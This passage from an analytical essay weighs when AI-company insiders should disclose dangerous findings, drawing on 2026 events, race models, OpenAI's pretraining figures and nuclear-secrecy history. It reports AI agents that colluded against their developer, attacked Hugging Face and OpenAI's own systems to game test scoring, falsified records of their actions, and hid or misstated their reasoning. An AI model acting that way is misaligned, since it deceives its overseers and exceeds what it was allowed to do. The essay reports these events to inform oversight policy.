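It is harder to tell whether secrecy was a pretext in a 2026 dispute at OpenAI. That autumn the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, while investigating a leak about its models' internal design. OpenAI told the press that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with outsiders and never received a written explanation of what they were accused of mishandling.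 According to Hindustan Times, they had been warning colleagues that some new designs could make models harder to understand or control.

A model's design is a real trade secret, since a rival could copy it. It also matters to public safety if it determines whether anyone can follow the model's reasoning. From what the two sides have said, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was protecting its designs, getting rid of critics, or both.

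The researchers had already criticised OpenAI and its technology in public. In September, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad that he was allowed to say so, while Balesni put the chance that AI would kill everyone above 10%, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. If OpenAI's account is accurate, the three were fired for how they handled information and could have kept voicing such fears. An employee who noticed this would conclude that it is fairly safe to publish opinions but not evidence. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the three told OpenAI's oversight bodies they feared the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

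### The Axios report of November 2026

The warnings Mills published in Axios on 24 November 2026 contained a lot of opinion and little evidence. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told her anonymously that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their newest models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

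Her report fits mostly into the two lowest of the five levels of disclosure.

| Level of disclosure | What Axios reported |
|---|---|
| A bare alarm | Many employees think the newest models are too dangerous to release |
| The existence of a capability | The models have advanced rapidly in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research. They are hard to contain in tests, and some hide their reasoning or give a false account of it |
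| Its measured size | The models are "far more powerful" than public ones, with no figures |
| The general approach | Reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, is behind much of the progress |
| The working method, code or weights | Nothing |

Very little of this would help a rival or a criminal. Every frontier developer already used reinforcement learning, so naming it gave rivals no new direction. The strength of the unreleased models was also public, since an Anthropic mathematician had already used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, counterfactual possession was close to certain for nearly everything on the list. A rival could be interested to learn that some models disguise their reasoning, but mainly as a reason to check its own models.

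The lack of detail also makes the warnings hard to check. Mills did not say which model the hidden reasoning involved, how often it happened, or in which tests. A person "familiar with the internal debates" may have read the test logs or only heard about them, and some of the sources worked outside the two companies. Having two dozen sources is good evidence that the fear is widespread, but weaker evidence that it is justified, because their judgements were probably not independent.

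An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that a model can be dangerous even if it never leaves the company, and that Anthropic might slow its work even at a cost to itself. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Neither spokesperson confirmed or disputed what the sources had described. IBTimes UK noted that the report included no response from executives to the charge that they would put profits first.

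Some people hope to make the models safer by keeping them inside the companies and offering only limited access through products for business, science and mathematics. Business Today's *Stop training new models* reports that researchers warned that internal testing and use also carry risks. If companies kept their best models to themselves, outsiders would have even fewer chances to see a danger first-hand and would depend more on insiders to report it.

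Several legislators responded within a day. Mills (2026), in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, quotes four senators. Mark Kelly wanted safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies, Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until the following year, Chris Van Hollen urged Congress to step up, and Bernie Sanders demanded an immediate pause in advanced AI development. In the House, Greg Casar wanted the public to hear directly from the employees, IBTimes UK reported. None of these calls came with a date for a hearing or a subpoena. They show that an anonymous alarm can get legislators' attention, but not that it can get them to act.

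Four of these five politicians are Democrats, and the fifth, Sanders, is an independent who caucuses with them. In September, senators from both parties had demanded information from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). They could ask about specific events on specific days, and OpenAI could not deny that the attack had happened. The Axios report gave legislators much less to ask about. However, one comparison can't show that the extra detail is why senators from both parties responded, since a break-in at another company is alarming in itself.

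### Why proof can be hazardous

People who don't want to act on a vague warning can easily find a reason to dismiss it. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote an essay saying that developers were growing powerful systems they did not fully understand. David Sacks, the White House official in charge of AI policy, accused him of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that Anthropic was frightening the government into rules that would suit the company. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought Clark was sincere, but he based this on long experience of judging what companies say, and Clark's essay could not settle the question. In 2026 President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax", as Boston 25 News reports. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, called them a distraction,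 according to Tom's Hardware.

Such dismissals are sometimes reasonable. A company that wants to advertise its model, or to burden smaller competitors with regulation, could publish the same general warning as a company that is truly frightened, and listeners couldn't tell the two apart from the words alone. An individual who gives up a good job to speak is harder to accuse of marketing, which probably helps explain why Coxon attracted so much attention. But his resignation shows only that he believes what he says, and he could still have misjudged the danger.

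An insider needs evidence to show that she is right as well as sincere, and the most convincing evidence may be the most dangerous to publish. The hypothetical employee could convince doubters by releasing the complete test logs, which would let security experts trace how the model broke into all fourteen networks. But criminals could use the same logs to attack real networks where some of the flaws had not been repaired. If she published only the summary figure, she would give criminals almost nothing they could use, but she would have no good reply if the company called the test unrepresentative.

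This conflict is most severe for capabilities that people could misuse, and milder for loss of control, because the model's behaviour is mostly safe to describe. The Axios sources could probably have disclosed how often a model hid its reasoning, and in what sort of task, without helping anyone do harm. They may have held back for fear that their employers would identify them, and the recent dismissals at OpenAI had given them reason to be careful.

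An insider can also add details that make a claim checkable without making it more useful to attackers, such as the date of the test, the title of the report and the number of people who received it. A legislator who knows the title can ask for the document by name, and the company then has to produce it, refuse, or deny that it exists. The insider still takes a personal risk, since such details narrow down who could have leaked them. The details also achieve nothing unless somebody trustworthy gets to read the document.

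### Letting an outsider see the evidence

The insider would not need to publish her proof if an outsider the public trusts could examine it and publish only the conclusions. METR tried something close to this when it investigated the Hugging Face attack and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August 2026. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at roughly $400,000.

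OpenAI gave the investigators a record of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. On the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this left their picture incomplete, OpenAI supplied a much broader set for the third visit. They estimated that they eventually saw a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board during the week in question.

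They concluded that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had been looking for a way to cheat on their test and seem to have attacked to learn how the scoring worked. They also researched ways to falsify records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications. This information is valuable to regulators and other developers because it shows that agents can cooperate against their developer's wishes and try to conceal it.

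OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. METR's private report to the company contained more than a hundred passages of the agents' original reasoning, but OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures about the transcripts and some background on how it had trained and used the unreleased model behind most of the attack. The stated reason for all these cuts was intellectual property. METR itself left out the names of some outside services that nobody had yet publicly connected with the attack.

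A reader who knows only that a company has edited a report can't tell how much to trust it. METR dealt with this by stating on the first page that, except where marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers can't verify the statement, but METR would damage its own reputation if it turned out to be false. The statement is a stronger assurance than a company can give about its own redactions. OpenAI had more control over an earlier post, in which METR (2026) described its tests of the model GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the whole post.

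People believed the report. According to Hindustan Times, it laid the groundwork for the first national panic over AI safety, and Coxon described reading it as a shock. So an account can be persuasive even if it withholds technical details. But METR had an easier task than an insider usually would, because OpenAI and Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, so METR didn't have to persuade anyone that it had happened.

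The limits on what the investigators could examine seem more serious than the cuts to what they wrote. OpenAI set the scope, and METR focused on the week from 7 to 13 July. The investigation excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the earlier incidents during training, and the company's plans to prevent a repetition. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, thinks the break-in at OpenAI probably matters more for judging how severe the incident was, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a republished New York Times report. METR's statement on the first page doesn't address these limits, because it covers only information that METR had and OpenAI removed.

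The investigators also had too little time to read everything. Many transcripts were extremely long, so METR gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors and tended to accept the attackers' view of events, and METR could not rule out that the agents had sometimes been deceptive. METR also acknowledges, as it did in its *Frontier Risk Report*, that concern for its relations with companies affected some of its wording and redactions.

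Most of these weaknesses arise because the company decides whether to let the investigators in. The news site The Decoder reports that, soon after the attack became public, METR urged developers to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the findings. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, points out that outsiders already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose owners also care about their intellectual property. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wants incident reporting to be mandatory. In the article that The Indian Express republished, he says he believes the attack was unprecedented but can't be sure, because companies report such incidents only if they choose to.

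Developers have since started to give outsiders more regular access. Anthropic has offered METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, except to categories of information it considers too likely to leak, such as model design. OpenAI ran a trial with METR and Redwood, and METR disclosed that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. If such an evaluator worked at the hypothetical employee's company, the employee could point them to the test report. The evaluator could then publicly confirm that the model breaks into most well-defended practice networks, and leave out the route it took.

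For this to work, the employee has to be allowed to talk to the evaluator. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. He says the company later dismissed him for contacting a third party through "unsanctioned channels", although Scripps News quotes him as saying that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says he broke its policies on sensitive information. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how their staff may deal with auditors. Without them, an employee who directs an evaluator to the right file can't be sure that her employer won't treat it as grounds to fire her.

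## Does news of a breakthrough speed up rival developers?

Charnock and colleagues feared that some disclosures would make rival developers speed up, but they did not test this. Several past disclosures give some idea of how rivals respond, though none was an experiment, and each time rivals also had other sources of information.

### Four ways in which news can help a rival

News that an approach has worked can redirect a rival's effort. Suppose the rival's managers are dividing their researchers among three approaches and don't know which will work. If they hear that another company has succeeded with one of those approaches, they can move people to it and persist through early failures.

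A hint about the approach saves the rival more time. Disclosing a measurement can also change how carefully the rival works. If the employee in the hypothetical case revealed that her company's model got into fourteen practice networks, a rival whose model gets into two might cut short its safety testing to catch up. A rival whose unreleased model gets into sixteen would learn that it was ahead and could slow down.

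News can also bring in money from investors and governments that would never read a technical paper. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, describe how hype attracts new developers and puts pressure on existing ones. They imagine twenty companies, all within three months of catching the leader. Each cuts back on safety to keep up, so average caution falls, which puts more pressure on the cautious companies. Their example of hype is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022, which appears to have sped up the race. An insider can't prevent this by leaving out technical details, because investors respond to the headline.

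### GPT-2 and GPT-3

The time between an announcement and a comparable model from someone else varies a good deal.

| What became known | Comparable model from another developer | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | OpenGPT-2, from two students at Brown University, August 2019 | 6 months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Gopher, from Google's laboratory DeepMind, trained by the end of 2020 and announced in December 2021 | 7 months to train, 18 to announce |
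| GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B, from Meta, which gave researchers the weights in May 2022 | 23 months |
| "Q*", a secret OpenAI project, November 2023 | None known before OpenAI's own o1 in September 2024 | More than 9 months |
| o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, January 2025 | 4 months |

These gaps are the longest the news could have taken to affect the rivals, but they don't show how long the rivals would have needed without it.

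OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months, but on the day it announced the model, it published a paper describing it and released a smaller version. Two students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, replicated the full model and announced their work in *OpenGPT-2: We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too*. They adapted the public code of Grover, the University of Washington's fake-news model, and gathered web pages in roughly the way OpenAI's paper described. They estimated the computing cost at about $50,000. OpenAI had already published so much that the students hardly needed proof that such a model was possible. The news probably did more to make the project seem worth doing, since OpenAI's refusal to release the full model had made it famous.

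GPT-3 was harder to copy than GPT-2, even though OpenAI again published a detailed paper, because it was more than a hundred times larger. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022) found that developers more often reached similar models by building on published research than by reproducing GPT-3 exactly, and that the cost of computing and a shortage of skilled engineers held many groups back. Wasil and colleagues cite Cottier's work for the view that GPT-3's release probably sped up the spread of similar models by creating publicity, revealing insights about algorithms and encouraging open-source tools. An announcement without technical details would create only the publicity.

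DeepMind had the money and engineers it needed, and it trained Gopher within months of the GPT-3 paper but didn't announce the model for a year. During that year, anyone judging OpenAI's lead from public announcements would have greatly overestimated it. An insider today could make the same mistake. She knows what her own company has but sees only what rivals have chosen to release, so she will tend to overestimate how much her disclosure would teach them.

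### From "Q*" to DeepSeek-R1

On 22 November 2023, just after OpenAI's board had dismissed and reinstated Sam Altman, Reuters reported that several of the company's researchers had warned the board in a letter about a discovery they said could threaten humanity. Some employees thought a project called Q* might be a breakthrough in the search for artificial general intelligence. It could reportedly solve mathematical problems at the level of a schoolchild. The Verge quoted a source who denied that the board had received such a letter. Altman later referred to an "unfortunate leak".

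The leaked insider warning described a capability and gave its name, Q*, and outsiders tried to work out the method from the name. Many guessed that it combined Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning, with A*, a well-known search algorithm. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told people to ignore the speculation. He said that nearly every leading laboratory was already trying to make models plan, and noted that OpenAI had hired Noam Brown, a researcher known for programs that play poker and the board game Diplomacy. Brown had announced the move that July and said what he meant to work on, so well-informed rivals could have guessed OpenAI's direction four months before the leak.

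In July 2024 Reuters reported that Q* had become a project called Strawberry, which aimed to improve reasoning. Two months later OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. No rival is known to have produced a comparable model in between. Some rivals may have started work because of the leak and not finished, and outsiders couldn't have seen that, but there is no good evidence that the leak sped anyone up by much.

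The release of o1 gave rivals far more information. They could use the model, and OpenAI told them that it had trained the model to reason by reinforcement learning. It also published charts showing that scores rose as the model got more training or more time to think. But it hid the model's full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. The charts used a logarithmic horizontal axis, so each step along it multiplied the computing power. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains that on such a chart it is hard to tell a clever method from brute force, meaning many attempts at the same problem. Rivals therefore learned that longer thinking raised scores, but not how efficient OpenAI's method was.

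DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. In January 2025 it released the weights of the finished model, R1, which roughly matched o1 in competition mathematics. In its paper on R1, DeepSeek credits the o1 series with being the first to improve results by lengthening the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering, so o1 at least gave DeepSeek a target. However, in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview came out, DeepSeek had already published the reinforcement learning algorithm it used for R1. Alibaba and Google also released early reasoning models before the end of 2024, and researchers at Berkeley and Google DeepMind had published a study of letting models think for longer that August. It seems unlikely that all of these companies started from nothing when o1-preview came out.

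DeepSeek also described two approaches that had failed, scoring each step of the model's reasoning and searching through a branching tree of possible steps. Outsiders had often suggested both as the secret behind o1. If DeepSeek tried them for that reason, the guesses slowed it down. Access to OpenAI's models may also have influenced DeepSeek's work. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the models' outputs. DeepSeek later denied doing so deliberately, but acknowledged that the web pages in its training data included answers generated by OpenAI's models.

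Within a week of DeepSeek publishing its method, a group at Berkeley reproduced the main effect in a small model that played a number game, for about $30. That is much easier than matching R1, but the difference between days and months fits the view that developers who know only the general idea still have most of the work to do, and that a full description removes nearly all of it.

News of a breakthrough can also affect the leading developer. After R1's release, Altman wrote that it was "invigorating" to have a new competitor and that OpenAI would bring forward some releases. President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry. But Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day because investors initially feared that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. News of a breakthrough therefore doesn't always attract more investment in AI.

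### How far behind are the rivals?

The research group Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines many tests. In January 2026, it estimated that Chinese models had lagged the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Most of the leading Chinese models have open weights, which anyone can download. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated that open models from all countries lagged the frontier by about three months on average.

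These figures give a rough measure of how soon rivals would have a capability anyway. If strong rivals typically reach a given level within three to seven months, the news that someone has reached it can save them at most that much time, and probably much less. The lag also suggests how long a capability stays out of reach for a gang that needs a free model without safeguards.

But Epoch measured the lag while developers were announcing their results, selling access to their models and losing staff to each other. Rivals might be further behind if everyone kept quiet. The lag for a particular skill can also be longer than the average, and the figures for hacking need separate treatment. An insider should ask how close rivals are to the capability she has seen, and whether it came from more computing power, which they can buy, or from an idea they may not have.

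### Two models of a race

A developer that feels pressed to speed up may also take more risks. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman used game theory to study this effect in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, *n* teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody.

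Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman used a model to work out how much safety each rival team would choose, given what it knows. In their model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team values a rival's success no more than a disaster.

- If no team knows any capability, even its own, all of them choose *s* = μ/(*ne*).
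- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*e*).
- If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the next team.

In each case, *s* cannot exceed 1. The formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams with the greatest enmity (*e* = 1). A larger μ means that skill matters more in the race relative to cutting corners.

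| What the two teams know | Chance of disaster if μ = 1 | Chance of disaster if μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0 |
| Their own capability | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Both capabilities | 0.67 | 0.42 |

Knowing where it stands in the race helps a team judge when cutting safety is worth the gamble, which raises the risk. If a team knows it is slightly ahead of a determined rival, it has to cut safety almost to nothing, or the rival will overtake it by doing so. Without that knowledge, the team can't tell whether a small cut in safety would win the race or make no difference.

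Real developers know roughly what their own models can do, so an insider's disclosure would move them from the second row, where teams know only their own capability, to the third, where they also know their rivals'. This adds 0.09 to the risk when μ is 2 and nothing when μ is 1. In this model, much more of the danger comes from teams learning their own capability, which a leak doesn't affect. When enmity is lower, learning about rivals can reduce the risk. If *e* and μ are both 0.5, the formulas give a chance of disaster of 0.78 when teams know only their own capability and 0.67 when they also know their rivals'.

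Individual cases also vary widely around the averages. When μ is 2 and *e* is 1, a team with a capability of 1.8 that knows nothing about its rival chooses a safety level of 0.9, which leaves a 10% chance of disaster. If it learns that the rival's capability is 1.7, it cuts safety to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. But if it learns that the rival's capability is 0.5, it can be completely safe and still win.

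Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager focused on these two effects in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). They too compared races in which capabilities are unknown, private or public. They found that disclosure lowers the risk when it shows that competitors are far apart and raises it when it shows that they are close. The overall effect depends on the race, so they don't share Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's general conclusion that more knowledge means more danger.

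The two papers differ mainly in how a team wins. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the team that is ahead wins, however small its lead, which makes a close race extremely dangerous. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a lead raises the chance of winning by an amount that varies between races. They call a race more decisive if a small lead raises that chance a lot, and they found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. If a small lead adds little to the chance of winning, a developer gains little by cutting corners, even after it learns that a rival is level. So an insider who wants to apply either model has to judge whether a company that finished a month late would lose everything or only some customers.

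Both models leave out the effects an insider most wants a disclosure to have. In both, the teams already understand how safety affects the risk, and no government can step in. A real disclosure can show developers that their systems are more dangerous than they thought, and give regulators grounds to restrain every developer at once.

### The case for locking down the laboratories

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, argued for secrecy in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay on the path to superintelligence. He wrote that American AI laboratories protected their secrets no better than ordinary technology start-ups and were in effect giving the Chinese government the key to artificial general intelligence. He wanted them to adopt the kind of security governments use for military secrets, with vetted staff, isolated data centres and strict limits on who sees what.

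Aschenbrenner worried about the theft of algorithms as well as weights. A better algorithm lets a developer get the same result from less computing power, so he thought stolen methods could be worth as much to China as a tenfold or hundredfold increase in computing. A training method discovered today may also go into every later model, while the weights of today's models will soon be out of date. He expected the most important discoveries to leak within a year or two unless the laboratories quickly improved their security.

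He also presented secrecy as a safety measure. He argued that the United States could spend some of a two-year lead making its systems safe, but with a lead of only two months it would have to race through the most dangerous stage. Wasil and colleagues make a similar argument about companies. They think indiscriminate sharing helps the least cautious developers most, and that a careful leader with a wide margin can invest more in safety. They also note that silence is easier to reverse than disclosure, since a developer can always publish later.

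This argument depends on the leading developer using its lead well, and secrecy makes it hard to check whether it does. Wasil and colleagues accept that concentrating power in a few companies might be undesirable if those companies turn out to be irresponsible. Under strict secrecy, outsiders would also miss the evidence that could persuade them to slow the race. Daniel Kokotajlo's case against developing such systems in secret rests largely on this point. If a company sees its models deceive their monitors and tells nobody, its competitors may keep using the same method because they don't know it is dangerous.

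Both sides can be right, because they are mostly talking about different information. Aschenbrenner's strongest examples are weights and training methods, which are data hazards or serious idea hazards. Evidence of deceptive behaviour needn't include either. But rules strict enough to stop spies would also make it harder for an employee to show a safety researcher what she has seen. Aschenbrenner ran into this problem himself when OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He says he had shared a document on safety with outside researchers for feedback, after removing anything sensitive.

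### OpenAI publishes its pretraining figures

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI deliberately gave its rivals a measure of its progress. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published how well thirteen of its models predict text after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Developers usually guard such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

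The measure is called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability that it assigned to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token, a word or part of a word, in a body of text the model hasn't seen. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities:

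log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

*N* is the number of tokens, and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would score 0. OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code. The typical probabilities in this table are geometric means calculated directly from the scores.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
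|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Next range | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Unknown, but probably transformative |

Small improvements in prediction have thus accompanied large changes in ability. Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which prediction score, as Pachocki stresses in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

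The speed of the recent change attracted the most attention. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to log-perplexity over time. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the newer rate, log-perplexity would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months, compared with nearly three years at the older rate. A government preparing for the next set of abilities would plan very differently for each rate.

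Pachocki admitted that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but decided that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this drawback. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. Developers can't agree on such limits if none of them will reveal how advanced their models are. Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a rapid series of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, faster than monitoring is likely to improve.

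### What the figures gave away

Some people had believed that pretraining was reaching its limits, and Raschka welcomed the figures as evidence from a closed lab that it was not. A rival that had shifted its money to other kinds of training can learn from the figures that bigger gains from pretraining are possible. The figures also give a mild hint about the approach. The newsletter thezvi points out that the scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from later stages of training. The improvement in pretraining began with GPT-5.3.

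OpenAI did not reveal how it achieved that improvement. Raschka wanted to see the scores plotted against the computing power used in training, which would show how much of the gain came from better methods rather than larger computers. The company's footnote about the gains is too vague for a rival to copy. It attributes them mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

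Microsoft could compare its own model directly with OpenAI's figures because it had access to OpenAI's test data and used the same tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. Within days its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, announced that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base had a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Other developers can't make such an exact comparison, because a different tokenizer or different data would change the score. Most rivals can therefore tell from the figures how fast OpenAI is progressing, but not precisely how far ahead of them it is.

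Nobody has shown that the disclosure sped up a competitor, and it is too recent for a new training run to provide evidence. Microsoft's first visible response was to publish a figure of its own. But a company quietly spending more to catch up would have no reason to announce it.

### Reactions and objections

Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI and said it had shared more than Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra of METR hoped other companies would follow. Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, argued that because OpenAI had released these numbers, they couldn't be very commercially sensitive. This doesn't follow, since OpenAI said that releasing them had a downside and released them anyway. Anthropic may also have had legal reasons to stay silent. According to thezvi, it was in the quiet period after its share offering until 14 December, and securities law makes new disclosures risky during that period.

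There is some doubt about what the figures mean. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about the economics of AI, was concerned that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI concedes that its sample of unseen code is small. OpenAI also changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have affected the comparison. Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses, as Mint's *Explained* reports:

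- Different developers test on different data.
- The score doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- It leaves out gains from later stages, such as chain-of-thought reasoning.
- Nobody knows the lowest score that is possible.

Xataka's *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos* suggests that OpenAI may also have wanted to stay in the news and set the standard by which others would have to measure themselves. A developer that proposes a limit near its own position could slow rivals that are about to overtake it. But OpenAI would also give up its own fast improvement, and it has not proposed a specific limit. Pachocki's plan doesn't define the safety milestone or specify who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

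Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support a limit on perplexity but think companies could cheat. A model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable yet have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to any text containing one. Auditors would notice that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which a perplexity limit wouldn't prevent.

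Larsen and colleagues' other objection is that, unless the agreement also restricted research, companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them in their largest models. These unused methods would accumulate during the slowdown, and if they leaked, a developer outside the agreement could apply them all at once. Secrecy would therefore matter more during a slowdown. Larsen and colleagues still think the time gained would probably be worth the risk. An employee of a company that kept to the limit could safely reveal that it had reached 0.70, and would help enforce the agreement if that result broke the rules. But leaking the method could give another developer the means to exceed the limit.

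## What do nuclear secrecy and its breaches show?

Much of what AI companies did after hearing of each other's breakthroughs is still private. The early nuclear age offers better evidence because archives have opened, and historians can compare what each government knew with what it did. Between the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938 and the first Soviet bomb test in August 1949, people with dangerous knowledge variously kept it secret, published it officially and passed it on through espionage.

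### Szilard's campaign for silence

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried since 1933 about nuclear chain reactions, in which each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that split more nuclei. Nobody in 1933 knew of an element that could sustain one. In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. The historian Spencer Weart (1976) reconstructed Szilard's campaign for secrecy from private papers and interviews in *Scientists with a secret*.

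Szilard tried again in January 1939, when he heard in New York that uranium nuclei could be split. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

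The next step was to find out whether a splitting uranium nucleus released neutrons, and how many. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris was one of the few that could measure this, so Szilard wrote to him on 2 February, suggesting secrecy and saying that a cable might follow. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris, mentioning his work on fission but not secrecy. No cable had come by March, when the French team reported that fission does release neutrons.

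Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing independently. Fermi disliked secrecy but deferred to the majority of his colleagues and asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers. On 31 March Szilard's friends cabled Paris with a more careful plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, which would establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in four countries would receive the manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed to withhold its results, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

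Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in open science, and his team thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb. They might also lose credit and funding if someone else published first, and they doubted that everyone would keep a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. An American news release had wrongly suggested that the Washington group had already announced the French result. On 22 April the team published an estimate of the number of neutrons, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. The news prompted scientists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps the Soviet Union, to alert their governments.

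Joliot-Curie defeated a plan that nearly everyone else had accepted, which looks like a clear case of the unilateralist's curse, but he did not know how many had accepted it. Weart notes that the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. So when an insider wants colleagues at other companies to stay silent, it matters who asks them and whether they can see that everyone else has agreed.

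### The secrets that held

Szilard had more success in 1940. He withheld his own long paper on nuclear reactors and persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis. Fermi had measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, which would determine whether carbon could be used in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but he complied after the Columbia administrator George Pegram asked him too.

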